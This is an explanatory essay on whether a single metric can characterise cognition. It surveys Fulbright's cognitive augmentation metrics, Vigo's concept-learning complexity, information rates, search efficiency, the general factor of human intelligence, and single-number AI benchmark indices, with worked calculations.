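# Can a single metric characterise cognition, or is a family of validated metrics needed?

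## What would a single metric of cognition have to do?

Cognition is mental activity such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, and computer scientists now test something similar in AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Both groups often condense their results into one figure, such as an IQ for a person or a capability score for an AI model. These figures come from metrics, which are rules for assigning comparable numbers to systems or processes. Researchers disagree about whether one metric could characterise cognition as a whole or whether several are needed, each tested separately.

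Ron Fulbright wanted to know how much of the thinking an AI system does when it works alongside a person. He found no agreed way to measure thinking, so in *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation* (a 2018 conference paper that he reposted online in 2022) he reviewed candidate measures from physics, information theory and the study of how people learn concepts. He writes that for many years he thought a single metric was possible. He now thinks it is not, and that researchers will have to develop a family of metrics and verify them empirically, because each candidate measures one characteristic of information, such as how ordered it is or how easily people learn from it, and misses others, such as how much it matters or how hard it was to produce. His conclusion rests on the shortcomings of the measures he reviewed, and does not prove that no single metric could exist.

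Any metric also presupposes some view of what cognition is. Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that there is no agreed definition because competing research traditions in cognitive science imply contradictory ones. For example, some traditions hold that cognition requires internal representations of the world, and others deny it. Facchin accepts that everyone can tell clear cases of cognition, such as recalling something, from clear non-cases, such as sneezing. A metric can therefore start from tasks that all sides count as cognitive, but claiming that it covers all cognition would require an agreed definition.

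### A process or an ability

A metric of cognition could measure a process or an ability. Fulbright describes a cognitive process as one that transforms data, information or knowledge, and measuring it would mean recording what changed and what resources the change consumed. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as an ability, a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perceptual and cognitive processes. They define artificial intelligence similarly, with algorithms in place of those processes.

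A pocket calculator and a mathematician both turn 17 × 24 into 408, so a metric that records only what happened to the information would give them the same value. A metric of ability would separate them, because the mathematician can also do many other things. Ability also differs from everyday behaviour. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity.

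Gignac and Szodorai report that the psychologist Arthur Jensen drew this distinction more sharply. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about memory by experimenting on himself alone. Nobody could discover the general factor of intelligence that way, because it summarises differences between people. Jensen concluded that it is a mistake to think of the general factor as a psychological process. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that, in test theory generally, an unobserved quantity may cause differences between people without describing anything that goes on inside one of them. A single number for ability would therefore not be Fulbright's single metric of the cognitive process, and such a number could still exist even if every process metric failed.

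Fulbright has moved partly from measuring process towards measuring performance. In *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (2022), he calls his earlier metrics "useless in a practical sense" because they depend on the fine structure of information, which is so hard to measure. He proposes measuring results instead, through cognitive accuracy, the tendency to produce the desired kind of answer, and cognitive precision, the tendency to produce nothing else. Even this simpler scheme uses two numbers, because a solver can consistently produce the wrong kind of answer.

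### Four jobs for one number

People want a metric of cognition to do at least four things: rank systems, predict how they will perform on new tasks, explain why they succeed or fail, and provide a unit that means the same everywhere on the scale. A number can rank systems and fail at the other three. For example, finishing places in a 100-metre race put the runners in order, but they are a poor guide to who would win a marathon and don't explain why the last runner was slow. The difference between places also varies, since the runner in second may finish a hundredth of a second behind the winner and a whole second ahead of the runner in third.

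A current AI score has some of the same limits. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* defines the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each of which counts for 25%. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of these scores, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total and rank, so a buyer who needed help with office documents or physics couldn't use the total to choose between the two.

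Predicting scores is harder than ranking systems, but a single number can partly be used to do it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated one capability number for each of 179 models from their results on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, that number and the benchmark's properties accounted on average for 81% of the variation in scores. This was an easier test than predicting results on new tasks, because the same scores had been used to make the estimates. The errors also differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies had optimised for different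 things.

A good prediction need not explain anything. A car's mileage is a fair guide to how soon it will break down, but it doesn't identify the faulty part. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) treats explanation and prediction as separate demands on AI evaluation. It requires explanations to refer to general capabilities that are meaningful to humans, and predictions to work for each new instance of a task, since a small change in wording or format can change the outcome. The paper proposed a set of scales because methods that did both had been "elusive so far".

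### Scales and units

Whether a metric has a usable unit depends on its type of scale. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains it with physical examples.

An ordinal scale conveys only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which, so a mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but not twice as hard. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. On the Kelvin scale, 60 °C and 30 °C are about 333 K and 303 K, so the first is about 10% hotter.

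The distinction matters when averaging scores. Suppose system A scores 0 and 9 on two tests and system B scores 4 on both. A leads, with an average of 4.5 against 4. If the scores are only ordinal, any relabelling that keeps them in the same order is equally legitimate, including taking square roots. A then has 0 and 3, B has 2 and 2, and B leads with an average of 2 against 1.5. Relabelling ordinal scores can thus reverse a ranking based on averages without any change in what the systems did. Stevens was cautious about test scores for reasons of this kind. His table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores as ordinal, next to street numbers, and standard scores as interval with a question mark. Standard scores, which include IQ, express a result as a distance from the group's average.

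Better methods can improve a scale. The Mohs scale is ordinal because it relies on scratching, but later methods put hardness on a ratio scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A unit can also be partly conventional. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out in 1896 that different thermometer fluids expand at different and unevenly related rates. In his view, there was no fact about which fluid expands uniformly until scientists chose one as the standard, so what counted as equal steps of temperature depended partly on that choice. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite temperature and the metre to argue that nothing in principle prevents a similar consensus for cognitive capabilities. That seems right, but an agreed unit still has to behave the same way wherever people use it.

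### Correlation and factors

The usual evidence that one number might be enough comes from correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of scores go together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If three people score 1, 2 and 3 on a vocabulary test and 1, 3 and 2 on a puzzle test, the correlation is 0.5. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the tests have in common, here a quarter. When all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, psychologists call this a positive manifold. Human cognitive tests show this pattern, and Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50.

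Factor analysis is a method for finding how few unobserved dimensions could reproduce a table of correlations. In the simplest version there is one factor, and each test score consists of a contribution from that factor plus a part peculiar to the test. The loading expresses how strongly the test is related to the factor. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should therefore show these correlations:

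- tests 1 and 2: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- tests 1 and 3: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- tests 2 and 3: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to calculate the loadings from them. Multiplying the two correlations that involve test 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other tests' loadings and leaves the square of test 1's loading: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. Test 1's loading is therefore 0.8, and the factor accounts for 64% of the variation in that test.

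With three tests the calculation always works out, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. With a fourth test, real data can fail to fit a single factor. If the fourth test's loading is 0.5, its correlations with the other three should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives two correlations to multiply. Pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168. The other two splits, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, also give 0.168. A single factor requires these three products to be equal, apart from sampling error.

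### Latent variable or index

Even a good fit does not show what the factor is. It may be a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers assume causes the scores, as temperature causes the readings on a thermometer. Or it may be an index, which combines scores under a chosen rule without assuming that they share a cause. *Indexing vs. Measuring*, a short note on test theory, gives the example of socioeconomic status, which is made up of its indicators rather than being their cause.

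The change in a price index depends on how its items are weighted. If bread rises by 10% and fuel falls by 5%, the index rises by 2.5% when the two have equal weight, but falls by 2% when fuel has 80% of the weight. Both results can be right, because households spend differently, whereas two thermometers that give different temperatures for the same object cannot both be right.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, apply the distinction to IQ. On the traditional view, the general factor is a common cause that any suitable set of tests can measure. They favour the mutualism model, in which abilities such as memory and language strengthen one another as a child develops. This also produces positive correlations among all the tests, but without a common cause. IQ would then be an index like the Dow Jones average. A different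 set of tests would yield a different quantity, and the choice of tests would rest on practical grounds, such as how well the total predicts success at school or work. Kovacs and Conway (2019), in *Life Beyond "General Intelligence"*, start from a different theory but also conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities.

The statistics alone do not settle which kind of number someone has. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost, uses a latent-variable model to estimate one capability number per AI model, and calls it "an aggregator of characteristics". Besides its weighted average, Artificial Analysis publishes a second single number, the Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability from item response theory. Showing that this number is like a temperature would require evidence that other suitable tests lead to the same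 quantity, which a more elaborate formula does not provide.

### Ability and difficulty on one line

Item response theory is a family of models that give the chance of success on a task from the test-taker's ability and the task's difficulty. It came from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, it enables comparisons between students who sat different exams. The simplest version has one parameter for each task:

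P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With ability 2 and difficulty 1, the difference is 1 and P = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. With ability 1 and difficulty 2, P is 0.27. A student who gets 73% on an exam of difficulty 0 therefore has the same ability as one who gets 50% on an exam of difficulty 1. To make this comparison, examiners need something that links the two exams, such as shared questions or students who took both.

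Ho and colleagues use a similar curve, with benchmarks in place of questions and an extra parameter for how steeply scores on each benchmark rise with capability. They write that "of course" a single number does not cleanly capture what models can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. Their scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its steepness at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable, because moving the zero down by one unit would change the ratio to 1.40.

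Differences on such a scale depend on the assumed shape of the curve. If one stretched the upper end of the ability scale and bent the curve to match, the model would fit the same scores equally well, but steps that had been equal would no longer be equal. The choice of curve determines which steps count as equal, much as the choice of fluid did in Mach's thermometers.

Psychologists still argue about whether this amounts to measurement, a dispute described in the online text *Measurement Theory*. Joel Michell and others hold that standard practice may fail to show that psychological attributes are quantities. They prefer a stricter method, additive conjoint measurement, which checks whether the joint effects of two attributes are ordered in a way that permits equal-interval scales for both. Denny Borsboom and colleagues reply that modern test theory, particularly item response theory, already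 provides useful tools. The dispute matters little for ranking systems but a good deal for claims that AI progress has sped up, because those claims are about the size of differences.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. A construct is an unobserved attribute, such as reasoning, that a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of that construct. Bathroom scales that show 70 kilograms every morning are reliable, but that doesn't make the reading a valid measure of fitness.

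The same mistake is easier to make with AI models. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. It applied ordinary factor models to a large collection of results and found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model scale. A score based on such a factor could rank models sensibly and change little when the tests were repeated, but it would largely measure size, even if people read it as reasoning ability.

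## Can cognition be measured by what it does to information?

Fulbright holds that a cognitive process transforms information, so one can try to measure the process by comparing its input with its output. He ranks data, information, knowledge and wisdom in rising order of value, and he looked for a quantity that changes as thinking turns one into the next. He found the physical limits on computation too fine-grained for this purpose. Using them, he writes, would be like judging a sports team's strategy from the voltages of neurons in the players' legs.

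### Entropy and the sorted list

Shannon entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures uncertainty about an outcome. An outcome with probability p carries −log2 p bits of information, so rarer outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over all possible outcomes:

H = −Σ p log2 p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times out of four has 0.81 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

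The algorithmic information content of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this measure in the 1960s, and it doesn't require probabilities. A short program can print "AB" a million times, whereas a typical random string of the same length needs a program that spells it out. No general procedure finds the shortest program for every string, so researchers have to estimate the measure. It also appears in a formal definition of intelligence called universal intelligence.

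Suppose someone puts eight cards, labelled A to H, in alphabetical order. If all 8! = 40,320 starting orders are equally likely, the uncertainty about the order is log2(40,320), or about 15.3 bits, before sorting and zero afterwards. But entropy calculated from the frequency of the letters stays at 3 bits per letter, because each letter makes up an eighth of the list before and after. The algorithmic content usually falls, since a program can print an alphabetical list without storing the order. For eight cards the reduction is tiny compared with the length of any real program, but for a million cards it is about 18.5 million bits.

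Fulbright objects that entropy and algorithmic measures give the sorted list less information than the jumbled one, when he expects a process that adds value to increase information. Letter-frequency entropy, however, stays the same. Where a measure does fall, it is because sorting removes the original order. A teacher who sorts a pile of essays by surname, for example, can no longer tell from the pile who handed theirs in first. The sorted pile is more useful even though it contains less information, so the objection is a reason not to treat information as value, rather than a reason to reject entropy itself.

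The fall in uncertainty can serve as a measure of the sorting task. Sorting eight cards removes 15.3 bits of uncertainty, and comparing two cards gives at most 1 bit, so no method of comparing pairs can guarantee to sort them in fewer than 16 comparisons. Leaving the cards alone removes no uncertainty, so sorting scores higher than doing nothing, as Fulbright wanted.

His other objection, that many cognitive processes do something other than change the order of things, is harder to answer. The answer to 17 × 24 follows from the question, so an ideal observer who knows arithmetic has no uncertainty about it even before the calculation starts. Much of reasoning consists of working out what follows from what one already knows, and Shannon's theory has no term for that effort. An experimenter could test how much this matters by varying a task's uncertainty and its number of reasoning steps separately,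 then checking which of them accounts for how long people take and the errors they make.

Two other formulas in Fulbright's review assign more information to structured systems. In 1990 Tom Stonier proposed that information falls exponentially as entropy rises, but this would give the most information to a perfectly uniform system, such as a page filled with the letter A. Fulbright's 2002 formula, I = m·exp(η log2(1/η)), avoids that result. Here m is the size of the system and η is its entropy as a share of the maximum. The value is m for both complete order and complete randomness, and peaks at about 1.7m when η is about 0.37. The idea came from research on cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules). Fulbright writes that it needs more development before it can give sensible values for human kinds of information.

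### How hard a concept is to learn

He thought a theory by the psychologist Ronaldo Vigo was more promising because it involves human understanding. Vigo's measure predicts how hard a category is to learn, and the usual test case is a classic 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Learners had to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects varied in three two-valued features, such as size, shape and shading. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) describes the six basic ways to divide them. In Type I, one feature determines the group, for example if all the large objects go in one group. In Type II, membership depends on whether two features match. In Type VI, a learner needs all three features for every object.

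According to Vigo's theory, which *An Introduction to Generalized Representational Information Theory (GRIT)* sets out, people learn categories by detecting what stays the same when something changes. To calculate the measure, one takes a feature, switches its value in every member of the group, and notes what share of the results are still in the group. After doing this for each feature, one squares the shares and adds them up to get Φ². The structural complexity of a group F is then

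ψ = |F| exp(−kΦ²)

where |F| is the number of members and k is a scaling constant. Fulbright's version sets k at 2 divided by the number of features, which here is 2/3.

If each feature is written as 0 or 1, the members of a Type I group might be 000, 001, 010 and 011. Switching the first digit takes every member out of the group, so the share that stays in is 0. Switching the second or third digit turns every member into another member, so both shares are 1. This gives Φ² = 2 and ψ = 4 × exp(−4/3) = 1.05. In a Type VI group, every switch takes every member out, so Φ² = 0 and ψ = 4.

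| Type | Members | Shares for features 1, 2 and 3 | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.05 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.05 |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | ½, ½, ½ | 2.43 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | ½, ½, ½ | 2.43 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | 0, ½, ½ | 2.87 |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.00 |

These values broadly match the classic result, in which adults learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III to V at about the same speed, and Type VI slowest. The order is more trustworthy than the numbers, which depend on the formula. The worked examples in *An Introduction to Generalized Representational Information Theory (GRIT)* fit an earlier formula, with exp(−Φ) in place of exp(−kΦ²), which gives 1.47 for Type II instead of 2.05 but produces the same order. Results about order therefore cannot show which formula has the right units.

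The main rival is Boolean complexity, which Jacob Feldman proposed in 2000. It counts the terms in the shortest logical description of a group. Type I needs one term and Type II needs four ("the first two features are both 1, or both 0"). Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, reported that an earlier version of his measure predicted difficulty well for the 41 category types Feldman had studied, without fitting any parameters to the data.

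Neither Boolean complexity nor Vigo's measure was clearly better when Pape and colleagues compared them on later data of Vigo's, from students who learned to classify pictures of flasks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and observed orders are identical. On the six classic types, Boolean complexity reached 0.94 and Vigo's measure 0.81. On the largest set, 19 categories with four features and four members each, Vigo's measure did better, with 0.86 against 0.79. Each measure did better on some of the remaining sets, but these contained only three to six categories each, so swapping two categories in the order could change the correlation a lot.

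A more serious problem for both is that the order of difficulty depends on the learner, the features and the instructions. Four rhesus monkeys found Type II harder than Types III to V. Children aged 3, 5 and 8 found it the hardest of the four types they tried. Adults also find it harder than Types III to V when the features are difficult to separate, as with hue, brightness and saturation. Even with easily separated features, newer experiments found that adults learned Type II faster than Types III to V only when the instructions encouraged them to look for rules or attend to particular features. Vigo's value for Type II is the same, 2.05, in all these cases.

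Pape and colleagues tried to cover both orders with a measure based on Shannon entropy. They calculated how uncertain an object's group remains once the learner knows none, one, two or all three of its features, and added up the results. They used the lowest uncertainty at each step for learners who can pick out the most informative features, and the average for learners who cannot. Type II scores 2 on the first version and 2.67 on the second, which moves it from second easiest to second hardest. Across the six types, the two versions accounted for 83% and 97% of the variation in error rates in the corresponding experiments.

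Entropy does well here because it measures the learner's uncertainty about the right answer, not the disorder of the material. But the right version of the measure depends on the kind of learner, so a formula that takes only the material as input cannot give one difficulty value for everyone. A good test would first establish whether each learner can attend to single features, choose the version on that basis, and then predict results on new categories. Pape and colleagues published such predictions for the averaged version, which nobody had tested beyond the six classic types.

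### Gain, work and augmentation

In Vigo's theory, the information that an object carries about its category is the percentage change in structural complexity when one removes the object. Fulbright applied the same ratio to a cognitive process and called the result cognitive gain:

G = (ψ_out − ψ_in) / ψ_in

A negative gain means that the material became easier to learn. He defined cognitive work as the absolute change in complexity plus the complexity of any intermediate results that the thinker threw away:

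W = |ψ_out − ψ_in| + ψ_lost

The other metrics are ratios of these. Cognitive efficiency is G/W, and cognitive power is G or W divided by time. The augmentation factor is an AI system's work divided by the work of the person it works with, or the AI's gain divided by the person's gain. It is 0 for a person working alone and above 1 when the AI does more than the person.

Suppose a person reduces the complexity of some material from 4 to 2 in 20 seconds, an AI system reduces it from 2 to 1 in 2 seconds, and neither discards anything. The person's work is 2 and the AI's is 1, but both have a gain of −50%. The augmentation factor is therefore 0.5 by work and 1 by gain, so it is unclear whether the AI did half as much as the person or the same amount. The AI's power, measured as work per second, is five times the person's (0.5 against 0.1).

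The example also shows defects in the formulas. Efficiency is negative for both partners, although both made the material simpler. Fulbright adds the partners' gains, which here gives a total of −100%, but complexity fell by only 75%, from 4 to 1. He also wrongly gives the range of gain as −1 to +1. The full set of eight objects has a complexity of 1.08, so cutting it down to the four in Type VI gives a gain of about +2.7.

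Even with better formulas, one number would not be enough. Fulbright notes that characterising a cognitive process takes both gain and work. Someone who drafts ten openings for a speech and then goes back to the first has a gain of zero but has done a lot of work. So his scheme for measuring a single process was already a small family of metrics, and neither metric would measure whether the opening was any good. Researchers could test whether calculated work predicts people's effort and errors better than time spent does. According to Fulbright, nobody had yet used the metrics to make a testable prediction.

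### What the case studies measured

In an experiment, Fulbright measured accuracy and precision instead of gain and work. He gave 46 students ten minutes to list solutions to a problem at a shooting range, where fragments of clay targets harm the grass. A third received no help, a third received five suggestions, such as "use a disposable object", and a third received ten. The suggestions stood in for advice from an AI system. Fulbright chose them to steer students towards changing the target, for example by making it biodegradable, because most people first think of protecting the field.

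The share of solutions that involved changing the target was 27% without help, 40% with five suggestions and 47% with ten. Fulbright reports the rise from 27% to 47% as a 74% increase in cognitive accuracy. The share of other solutions fell from 73% to 53%, which he reports as a 27% increase in cognitive precision. But the second share is just 100% minus the first. He had introduced precision as how tightly answers cluster, even around the wrong target, which this calculation doesn't measure.

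The study shows that hints move people towards the answers the hints point to. This shift would have counted as augmentation even if changing the target had been a bad idea. A better test would give a comparison group the same number of hints pointing elsewhere. Judges who didn't know which hints each person had received would then rate the quality of the solutions.

*On the Augmentation of Cognitive Accuracy and Cognitive Precision in Human/Cog Ensembles* (Fulbright, 2023) reports two studies in which rules, examples and suggestions raised both measures on puzzles and inventive problems. These measures remain only loosely linked to cognitive work. *Does Using ChatGPT Result in Human Cognitive Augmentation?* (2024) defines augmentation as the extra cognitive work a person can do with help, but illustrates it with the 74% rise in accuracy. *Synthetic Expertise* (2022) proposes that a person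 and an AI system together count as an expert when their total cognitive processing reaches an expert's level. Applying that threshold would require the measurements that Fulbright had found impractical.

### Ten bits per second

Information processing can also be measured as a rate, which gives a single number. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. An advanced typist copying 120 words a minute makes about 10 keystrokes a second, each carrying only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. A record-holder at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube, which has about 2^65 possible arrangements, for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who recalled 1,467 binary digits after studying them for five minutes took in about 5 bits per second. The highest rates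 in their survey, for reading and recognising objects, are between about 30 and 50 bits per second. The differences between tasks are small compared with the intake of the senses, which they estimate at about a billion bits per second.

The rate depends on what the researcher counts. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key harder does not. The rate also depends on how predictable the text is. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.75 bits and the typist would score almost 48 bits per second. Zheng and Meister have good reason to use the lower figure, because typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

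The information rate leaves out most of the thinking between input and output. Deciding whether 221 is a prime number might take someone a minute, and the answer contains at most 1 bit. Copying a text takes little thought but scores 10 bits per second. By the typist's formula, a computer that copied a file at a million characters per second would score a million bits per second. Zheng and Meister also exclude activities such as dancing and dreaming, for which an information rate would be hard to define.

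To show that throughput is a general property of a person, an experimenter would need to test the same people on several tasks after equal practice, varying the number of alternatives and how likely each one is. The time taken should then rise in step with the number of bits, and people who are fast on one task should tend to be fast on the others. World records cannot show this because they come from different people, each highly practised at one task.

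### Beating a random search

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a number that would apply to any organism with a problem to solve, with or without a brain. They call it search efficiency:

K = log10(cost of a random search / cost of the organism's search)

K can compare either time or energy. A K of 0 means that the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means that it needs a tenth as much time or energy.

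Their first example is an amoeba that crawls 100 micrometres towards food by following a chemical trail. It takes about 100 seconds, while random movement would take 15,000 to 20,000, so K is about 2.2 to 2.3. The second is a flatworm that loses its head in a barium solution and grows a barium-tolerant one within 37 days. About 2,700 of its gene transcripts change in activity. They suppose that tolerance depends on getting the right ten, which gives 5.6 × 10^27 combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, going through all of them would take about 6 × 10^27 seconds. Compared with the flatworm's 37 days, that gives a K of about 21.

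Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as the random search used for comparison. The amoeba's figure is fairly stable, since a different formula for random movement changes it by about 0.3. The flatworm's figure is less stable, because K would be about 9 if tolerance depended on five genes instead of ten, and about 44 if it depended on twenty. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their assumptions conservative, but the calculation also assumes that the random search tries every combination. If a million combinations would work, K would fall by about 6. The K values of 2 for the amoeba and 21 for the flatworm therefore can't show how much more intelligent the flatworm is.

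K also doesn't measure how the organism finds its solution. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl gets there faster than one moving at random, so the formula alone would give it a positive score. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K does not automatically measure cognition in the fuller sense that critics demand, which requires representations of the world that can be wrong.

They also present K as additive across the stages of a problem, but this holds only when the savings multiply. Suppose each of two errands takes a random searcher 100 minutes and an agent 10. Doing one after the other takes the searcher 200 minutes and the agent 20, so K is still 1, not 2. To validate K, researchers could fix the problem and the random baseline in advance, disable the mechanism that is supposed to guide the search, and check that K falls towards 0. They would then need to test whether individuals with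 a high K on one problem also do well on a new one, which a marble could not do.

### Value, emotion and level

To show that the metrics ignore how much information matters, Fulbright imagines two sets of examples with the same structural complexity, one of pizza toppings and the other of data that identify a patient's cancer. The second matters far more. Value can sometimes be put into numbers, for instance by estimating how much a test result improves the choice of treatment. But that estimate depends on what the patient wants and which treatments exist, so it can't be made from the test result alone. Emotional effect, which Fulbright also wants to include, depends on the person too, since a diagnosis affects the patient and the laboratory technician differently even though both read the same words.

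Finally, he found that existing metrics don't capture the level of cognition. He uses Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme that ranks mental activities from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. In his view, the effort rises dramatically from one end to the other, and no existing metric separates easy processing from hard. But a task's level doesn't determine its difficulty. Memorising 1,467 binary digits belongs at the bottom of Bloom's ranking and making up a limerick at the top, yet far more people can make up a limerick. A metric of level would still need a separate metric of difficulty.

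## Do human abilities reduce to one number?

Mental tests offer a stronger candidate for a single metric than the information formulas do, because scores on different tests correlate positively, so one score can summarise much of the difference between people. Psychologists agree on this pattern but have argued for more than a century about its cause.

### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published correlations between each pair of six measures of schoolchildren's ability. Five were their results in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and the sixth was their ability to tell musical pitches apart. All 15 correlations were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between music and pitch discrimination. Even classics and pitch discrimination correlated at 0.66.

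Spearman proposed that every performance depends on one general ability, which he called g, and on an ability specific to that performance. The correlation between two measures should then equal the product of their loadings on g. In his data, the loadings are about 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French, 0.67 for pitch discrimination and 0.65 for music. They predict correlations of 0.84 for classics and French, 0.64 for classics and pitch, and 0.43 for pitch and music, close to the observed values of 0.83, 0.66 and 0.40.

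Modern tests show the same positive manifold. When a Scottish sample took the eleven parts of the revised Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, all 55 correlations between parts were positive, ranging from 0.14 between repeating digits and assembling puzzles to 0.72 between vocabulary and general knowledge. The general factor accounted for 48% of the variation in scores, calculated as the average of the eleven squared loadings.

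That is typical. The usual estimate is 40 to 50%, although *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 40 to 60%. The figure depends partly on the method. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) explains that principal components analysis, a popular shortcut, overstates the share because it does not separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each.

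### The same factor from different tests

If g is a property of people and not of a particular set of tests, different sets of tests should produce the same g. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave three test batteries to one group of people and found that the three general factors were completely correlated. Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated this in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries contained many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Four of the general factors correlated with one another at 0.95 or more. The fifth factor's correlations with the others went as low as 0.77. It came from the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which has only four parts, all puzzles about patterns of shapes.

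These are correlations between factors in a statistical model that removes measurement error, so people's actual scores would correlate less strongly. They are still the best evidence that the general factor is more than a by-product of one test publisher's choices.

They do not support Spearman's further claim that any test can measure g if it correlates highly enough with it. Major notes that the near-perfect correlations came from batteries of eleven or more tests. He drew random sets of two, four or eight tests from a large American twin study and concluded that simple general factors from such small sets are not accurate enough for theoretical research. The content of the tests also matters. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* gives the example of the ASVAB, a test battery that relies heavily on acquired knowledge. Its general factor may be very different from one based on reasoning puzzles.

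### Abilities beneath the general factor

Researchers soon found that some pairs of tests correlate more strongly than Spearman's single shared factor allows. In the Scottish data, copying patterns with blocks and assembling puzzles have loadings of 0.70 and 0.56 on this factor, which predict a correlation of 0.39, but the actual correlation was 0.58. Both tasks involve shapes and evidently share something that vocabulary and arithmetic lack.

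In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate "primary mental abilities" in place of g. A reanalysis showed that a general factor could also explain his data, and he later accepted that the seven abilities correlated with one another. Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid ability, for solving unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, for using what one has learned. He and his student John Horn then added others, such as visual and auditory abilities, but no general factor above them.

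John Carroll combined these ideas in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 earlier data sets. He arranged abilities in three levels, and his scheme merged with Cattell and Horn's to become Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. The middle level contains about ten broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, and the top level is g.

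A hierarchy of this kind gives both sides something to point to. Suppose every test has a loading of 0.8 on its broad ability, and every broad ability has a loading of 0.8 on g. Two tests of the same broad ability then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Tests of different broad abilities are linked only through g, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41. The variation in each test splits as follows:

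- 41% comes from g
- 23% comes from the part of the broad ability that g does not explain
- 36% is peculiar to the test or is measurement error

People who favour a single number can point out that g is the largest shared influence on every test, while those who favour several can point out that it leaves unexplained 59% of the variation in each test and more than a third of the variation in each broad ability. They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether to ask which single number is best or whether the best one is enough.

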